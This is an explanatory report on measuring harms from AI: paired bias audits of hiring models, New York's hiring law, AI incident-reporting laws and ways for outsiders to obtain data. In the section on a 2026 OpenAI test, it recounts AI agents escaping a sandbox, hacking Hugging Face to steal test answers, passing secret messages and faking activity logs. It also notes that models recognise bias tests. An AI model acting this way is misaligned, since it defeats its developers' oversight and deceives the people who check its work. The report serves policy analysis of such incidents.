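The tool accepted 25.5% of the white applicants and 24% of the Black ones. The 905 pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap, so it depends only on the other 95:

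gap = (55 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 percentage points

With b pairs in which only the white applicant succeeded, c pairs in which only the Black applicant did, and n pairs in total, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √94.8 ÷ 1,000, or 1.9 percentage points. The gap could be anything from 3.4 points in favour of white applicants to 0.4 points in favour of Black applicants, so the test hasn't shown any bias. If 10,000 pairs gave the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points and the interval would run from 0.9 to 2.1 points in favour of white applicants, which would be good evidence of bias.

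### Two audits of language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, invented matching candidates, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each one a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name.

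GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The formula gives a margin of 0.30 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

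Gao and colleagues suggest that companies trying to train bias out of their models may have overcorrected and later come closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the evidence for the original bias comes from one old model.

The racial gap also leaves out many decisions that a name seems to have changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although its racial gap was only 3 points. Most of these differences cancelled out, because some Black candidates lost to otherwise identical white ones and others won. Some of the differences may be random variation in the model's answers, but a candidate who loses an interview that way has still been rejected arbitrarily, and this could happen to thousands of people even if a model had no racial gap.

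Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the result depends on how researchers ask the question. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage to five newer models. Each request asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

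The two audits contradict each other less than they appear to. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models were about one point or less. The audits had only one model in common, and they used different candidates and instructions. The loan result is less certain than the hiring result because the loan ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

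In Vohra and Ravikiran's obvious tests for bias, four candidates had identical applications under different names. The models always ranked the candidates equal, and when asked what such a test had been for, they identified it as a check for bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. But a regulator who relied on such a test would learn nothing about how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical.

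Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality, and the models' responses then identified the task as a bias test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any measured demographic difference, and possibly more. An applicant who lost out because her file came fourth would have no reason to suspect it, and she wouldn't appear in any statistics on discrimination.

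### From a biased test to people rejected

The gap found in a test is a rate of harm under test conditions, so to estimate how many people were harmed, we also need to know how many were screened. If employers screened 1,000 Black applicants using GPT-3.5-turbo exactly as Gao and colleagues did, the 2.12-point gap would mean about 21 fewer interviews than if those applicants had white names. For a million applicants, it would mean about 21,200 fewer. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, because employers don't publish how many applications each model screens, and researchers seldom have a legal right to find out.

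The rate may not carry over to real hiring either. An employer may give the model a full CV and detailed instructions, or have a person read the applications it rejects. The gap could then be larger, smaller or reversed. Not every interview leads to a job, so 21 lost interviews might mean two or three lost jobs.

A lawsuit may eventually supply better numbers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use that software. If so, even a small bias could affect many people. But the claims are still unproven, and tests of other companies' chatbots provide no evidence about Workday's product.

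### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated tool to help make hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has given the required notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

These audits compare how often a tool selects people of each race and sex, rather than using paired tests. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes them as studies of "disparate impact". If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A low ratio could come from bias or from real differences between the applicants, and a high ratio could hide bias against a group whose applicants were stronger. The audits don't cover age or disability.

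In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies, it found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

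For the same companies under the same law, officials counted one violation and auditors counted 17 potential ones, several of which may come from a single company. The auditors' figure also isn't a count of discrimination victims. A company with a fair tool breaks the law if it fails to publish an audit, and a company with a biased tool can comply because the law doesn't set a ratio that the tool must reach.

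*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) lists inconsistent handling of complaints and limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings. Better handling of complaints would help less than more proactive enforcement, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice doesn't know she has anything to complain about. The DCWP has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. The city's own use of AI has a similar problem. City & State (2026) reports that New York relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

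### Was the human process worse?

Every figure so far counts harms from decisions in which software played a part. To know whether the software made people worse off, we would have to compare those decisions with the ones officials, detectives and managers would have made without it.

Hiring has the best evidence, because economists have run paired tests on human employers for decades. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, the callback rate was about 3.2 percentage points higher for applications with white names than for those with Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent around 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Both figures come from Gao and colleagues' review. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points falls between the two, and most later models had smaller gaps, usually in the other direction.

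By this measure, replacing human screeners with a recent model would probably reduce discrimination against Black applicants, although some models would introduce discrimination against white applicants. But a gap in percentage points means little without the overall success rate. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of Black applicants, so a gap of 3.2 points gave white applicants a 50% better chance. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested shortlisted 56% of applicants, so the same gap would improve the favored group's chances by only about 6%.

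Software can also do more harm than people with the same error rate, because many employers may use the same model. Suppose ten managers each have a one-in-two chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten companies instead use the same model, with the same settings and the same one-in-two error rate, the chance that they all reject her is one in two.

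In welfare, the harm grew mainly because automation reduced the work each decision took. Australian officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but staff checked discrepancies by hand, about 20,000 a year. Robodebt raised that to about 20,000 a week. At the same error rate, the staff would have made far fewer mistakes.

Nobody has a comparable figure for policing. Witnesses picked innocent people out of line-ups long before facial recognition, and a tool that led detectives to the right person more often could reduce wrongful arrests overall. Detroit's police adopted stricter rules after three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement, and their facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). A rise or fall in the city's total wrongful arrests over the same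 period would be some evidence of the software's effect, but Detroit would need to count all its wrongful arrests, including those in which police used no software.

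## What would mandatory reporting and outside access to data reveal?

A rejected job applicant can't report a harm she never learns about, and companies that know of harms can usually keep them private. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. But as of December 2026, these laws cover few companies and few kinds of harm, and none has led to a published total of incidents.

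### Who must report what

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening CVs and assessing loan applications. Article 55 applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of "frontier" models, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes as trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

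| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National regulators | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office |
| How fast | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
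| In force | In practice, mostly from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Public access | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary | Reports exempt from public-records law |

A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting under Article 55. Companies that sign it agree, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

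Article 55 is the only EU duty fully in effect. The AI Office's power to enforce it kept its start date of August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Article 73 was due to start on the same day, but amendments in July postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (see the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay doesn't formally cover Article 73, because it applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until it takes effect, Article 73 probably covers few systems.

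New York opened its registration portal on November 10. Companies that break the state's law face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

A report to California needs only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no reports so far, and the state's first summary is due on January 1, 2027. A total of zero in that summary would be weak evidence of safety, because almost nothing meets the law's definition of an incident.

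### Four harms and the laws that would catch them

Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, a teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, a bank's software rejects a loan applicant because of his ethnic origin, and AI agents break into another company's computers. No court has tested how these laws apply to such cases, but their wording suggests the following.

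| Harm | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scam | No | Unlikely | No |
| Chatbot-linked suicide | Usually no | Possibly | Almost certainly not |
| Biased loan rejection | Yes, once the rules apply | Unlikely | No |
| Major security breach | Usually no | Probably | California said no in the best-known case |

The American laws fail on the first three because of their thresholds. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident" that has four categories, three of which require actual harm. One is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The other two cover deaths and injuries caused by the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. A single suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit any of these. Nor does a scam, even one with many victims,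 unless the losses from a single incident exceed $1 billion.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes death, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which ordinary chatbots and voice-cloning tools usually aren't. The suicide might still count under Article 55 if the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models, because the Act includes deaths that AI causes indirectly.

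Biased loan decisions are the clearest example of what Article 73 covers. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that software that judges a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, and the law firm A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what lenders would have to report. But I doubt there will be many such reports. The duty to report starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a biased model's rejections look like any others. Somebody would first have to run a paired test or compare outcomes across groups to find the bias.

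California's SB 53 also leaves out systems that governments use to score people and deny them services (CalMatters, 2025). A system like Robodebt could wrong hundreds of thousands of Californians without producing any reports under the law.

### The breach that California did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test was supposed to have no internet access, but AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

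Nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth category in the American definition could apply. For it to apply, the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the incident must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found each condition open to argument. They noted that public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

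On August 10 a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on their own investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the condition about deception look much easier to meet. But the investigators could establish this only because OpenAI had chosen to let them investigate, and they had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

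Arnold and Llerena mainly object that, under the definition, a company may have to finish investigating an incident before it knows whether it must report it. They would instead require a report whenever an incident reveals something unexpected, a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the problem.

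Some change to California's rules is likely. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and the state announced its next steps on November 18. Any expansion will make later totals hard to compare with earlier ones, because the count would rise even if incidents were no more frequent.

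### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine of these industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. California's law and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which many experts consider the best voluntary system, differ on nearly all seven.

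| Choice | California's SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Evidence for the state, with penalties for breaking the law | Learning from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | AI developers to a state office; the public may also report | Aviation workers to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety |
| How far the danger got | Mostly actual harm | Near misses and hazards as well as harm |
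| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The state | NASA, which removes it from the report |
| What happens next | Yearly summary; officials may share reports | Regular feedback on safety hazards |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet, so America's aviation regulator had NASA, which has no power over airlines, collect the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, so they may behave more like the railways.

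Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only of major harm would leave out more than 99% of incidents, and those could contain most of the warnings.

Mandatory reporting can reduce harm as well as record it. After American states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In the states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but these results suggest that the effect of a reporting law depends heavily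 on its exact wording.

Liability is harder to solve. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Offering AI companies the same protection would probably produce more reports and more candid ones, since fear of lawsuits now discourages companies from writing harms down. That protection could also leave a grieving family without the best evidence of what a chatbot told their child. One compromise would protect the report but not the underlying chat logs, so that a company would gain nothing in court by staying silent.

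A government hotline would not be enough either. In a European Commission poll on where consumers had reported faulty products, 81% named the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. People harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to its maker, if they complain at all. A law could require companies to count those complaints and report the totals.

A separate California law, SB 243, as signed in 2025, similarly requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like a count of helpline banners, these reports will measure referrals rather than the number of people in danger.

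### What crash reports can measure

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A crash can qualify if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies therefore don't have to decide whether the software caused the crash, and they can't leave out a crash by blaming the other driver.

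Researchers can then divide the crashes by miles driven, as Mengesha and colleagues did. They had to estimate the mileage because the federal rule doesn't require companies to report it. Requiring each company to report its crashes and mileage for the same month would take little extra effort and remove most of the guesswork.

Simply comparing recorded crashes would make automated cars look more dangerous relative to human drivers than they are, because a company has to report minor scrapes that two human drivers might settle between themselves. Crashes that set off an airbag or injure somebody give a fairer comparison, because they are harder to leave out of either record.

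A car has sensors that detect a crash, but a chatbot company usually doesn't know that a user has died. A rule could still require companies to report the deaths they learn of regardless of blame, as with car crashes. For example, a company that learned of a user's suicide might have to report it if the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot in the previous month, whatever the chatbot had replied. The total would include deaths that had nothing to do with AI, so researchers would still need a comparison group.

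### What side-effect reports can measure

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected harm from medicines and medical devices through MedWatch. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily, but according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers file about 90% of the reports because the law requires it.

These reports can't show how often a medicine causes a side effect, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the medicine. Analysts instead look for a medicine with an unusually large share of reports about one problem. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

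ratio = (share of the product's reports that mention the problem) ÷ (the same share for all other products)

Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots in the same way.

| Invented reports | Self-harm | Everything else | Share about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One companion app | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| All other chatbots | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |

The ratio is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, which would be a good reason to investigate the app. It doesn't mean the app's users are four times as likely to harm themselves. The app may attract people already at risk, or a television report may have prompted its users to come forward.

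The measure can also miss a real problem. If a billing error led to 3,000 more complaints about the same app, self-harm would make up 40 of 4,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would fall to 1. The warning would disappear even though the number of self-harm reports hadn't changed.

Side-effect reporting is probably the more realistic model for chatbots, because it can pick up kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for. But it would need a second stage in which investigators check signals against company logs or medical records. Without that stage, it would have much the same weakness as the news-based databases.

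### Should reporting go beyond the largest developers?

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University think New York's law is too narrow. In an October 2026 memo, summarised in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), they argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an AI agent. They say it would be better to consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

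One of Matias and Zhang's examples is a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to another. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it, so a reporting duty that covered only developers would miss such an attack. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy AI.

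The four test cases support a wider duty to report. The scam, the suicide and the loan rejection could all involve a model far below the frontier threshold, and the bank or the app's operator would be more likely than the model's developer to hear about the harm. America's system for tracking pesticide injuries works this way, drawing on farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several government agencies. But a wider duty would also cover thousands of small companies with little idea of what to report. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that AI incidents have no agreed standards yet, and they call for ways to make reporting cheaper.

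McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, thinks governments should instead begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and extend reporting to other harms later. Governments already know how to share information about software flaws, and companies accept that this protects them too. Companies would be more likely to resist a public list of people their products had harmed.

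This is persuasive as political advice, and it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would start a count of harms with the wrong cases. Most sexual deepfakes, biased rejections and harmful conversations involve no security breach, and if official totals covered only breaches, the public might reasonably conclude that breaches were the main problem. McGregor asks governments to label such data as covering AI *security* incidents, which would help.

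H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, could eventually cover more. It would define terms such as hazard, misuse and adverse event, and set out a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its definitions and thresholds.

The OECD has produced a common reporting framework of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. It doesn't oblige anyone to report, but two countries using the same criteria could add their totals together, or recognise that they had recorded the same event. The European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework. Its draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date the company detected it and the date of the report, so researchers could measure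 the delays that now distort recent counts. But they would need access to the completed forms, which the Act doesn't provide for.

### Getting data without waiting for a report

Outsiders can also study AI systems directly. The simplest way is to open a test account, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it posed as a 13-year-old girl. Researchers control what they ask, so they can put the same question to ten chatbots or repeat it every month. This measures how a system responds but not how often real users ask such questions. A company may also ban the accounts, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

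Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat histories, which people in the EU have a legal right to obtain. These cover months of real conversations and can show slow changes that a single chat can't. But donors may not be typical users. Suppose 2% of users have had a harmful conversation. If those users are three times as likely as others to donate, the rate among donors will be 5.8%. If they are a third as likely, perhaps from embarrassment, it will be 0.7%. The histories also contain private details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

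For social media, researchers in the EU have a stronger legal tool. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers access to data for studying risks to society. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts. Researchers who pass a stricter approval process can also request data that isn't public.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch tried to use Article 40(12) to find accounts that promote "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Marsh, its head of tech research, writes that X refused its request in June 2025, saying the project had no clear connection to the risks the law covers. X had rejected many other researchers in identical words. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual staff, but got no answer. Apple and Google gave it access to app-store data fairly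 easily, while Meta attached burdensome conditions, some of which made it hard to report harmful content.

This is one side's account of a dispute, but the European Commission reached a similar view. At the end of 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. By then AlgorithmWatch had been waiting for about half a year. The surge of sexualised images from Grok came weeks later. The data would be even more useful now. An EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, and it will be hard to tell whether the ban is working without independent access.

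Public posts tell researchers little about chatbots, though, since most conversations are private. To study those, they would need the companies' logs.

### Checking a random sample of logs

OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and Anthropic's on distorted judgement both come from company staff using company tools. An outside team could check such figures by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones the company's classifier didn't flag.

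The unflagged conversations are the difficult part. If reviewers read n of them and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. This rule comes from asking which rate p would give reviewers a 5% chance of finding nothing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose a classifier leaves about a million conversations unflagged. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the million could still include up to 300 harmful ones. To bring that limit down to 100, they would have to read 30,000 and again find nothing. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

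Having outsiders review thousands of conversations would cost little for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The bigger problem is privacy, because strangers would be reading about people's illnesses, marriages and money. Removing names helps only a little, since someone who describes their job, town and divorce may still be easy to identify. Reviewers could work on the company's premises under the same confidentiality rules as doctors, and take away only totals. Asking users for permission would be fairer to them, but it would skew the sample toward the kind of people who volunteer.

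The outside team should also draw its own sample from all of the company's traffic. A sample of only flagged or monitored traffic would have missed the months when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors.

Making companies report every suspicious conversation would be a mistake. Nearly all of the roughly one million reports that Amazon sent to America's child-protection tip line in 2025 were false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. A law that punishes companies for missing a case but not for sending useless reports will encourage them to over-report, and investigators may then reach the real cases too late.

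### Asking the whole population

National crime and health surveys already interview large random samples of people, most of whom have never complained to anyone. Adding questions about AI would be cheap, but the questions would need careful wording. A victim of phone fraud often can't tell whether the caller used AI, so a survey could instead ask whether the caller sounded like somebody she knew and whether she later checked with that person.

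Interviewers could also ask about suspicious calls that failed, which would help supply the missing denominator for deepfake scams. Health surveys could ask all respondents, including those who never use chatbots, about chatbot use and mental health, then ask the same people again a year later. That would provide the comparison group that collections of psychiatric cases lack.

Suppose a survey of 30,000 adults, roughly the size of the one used to measure crime in England and Wales, finds that 150 people, or 0.5%, lost money in the past year to a caller imitating someone they knew. In a country of 50 million adults, that would mean about 250,000 victims, with a 95% margin of error of 40,000. No existing count of AI fraud is nearly that precise. But if one person in 400 said yes by mistake, half of the 250,000 would not be real victims, so interviewers would need to call some of the 150 back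 and ask what happened.
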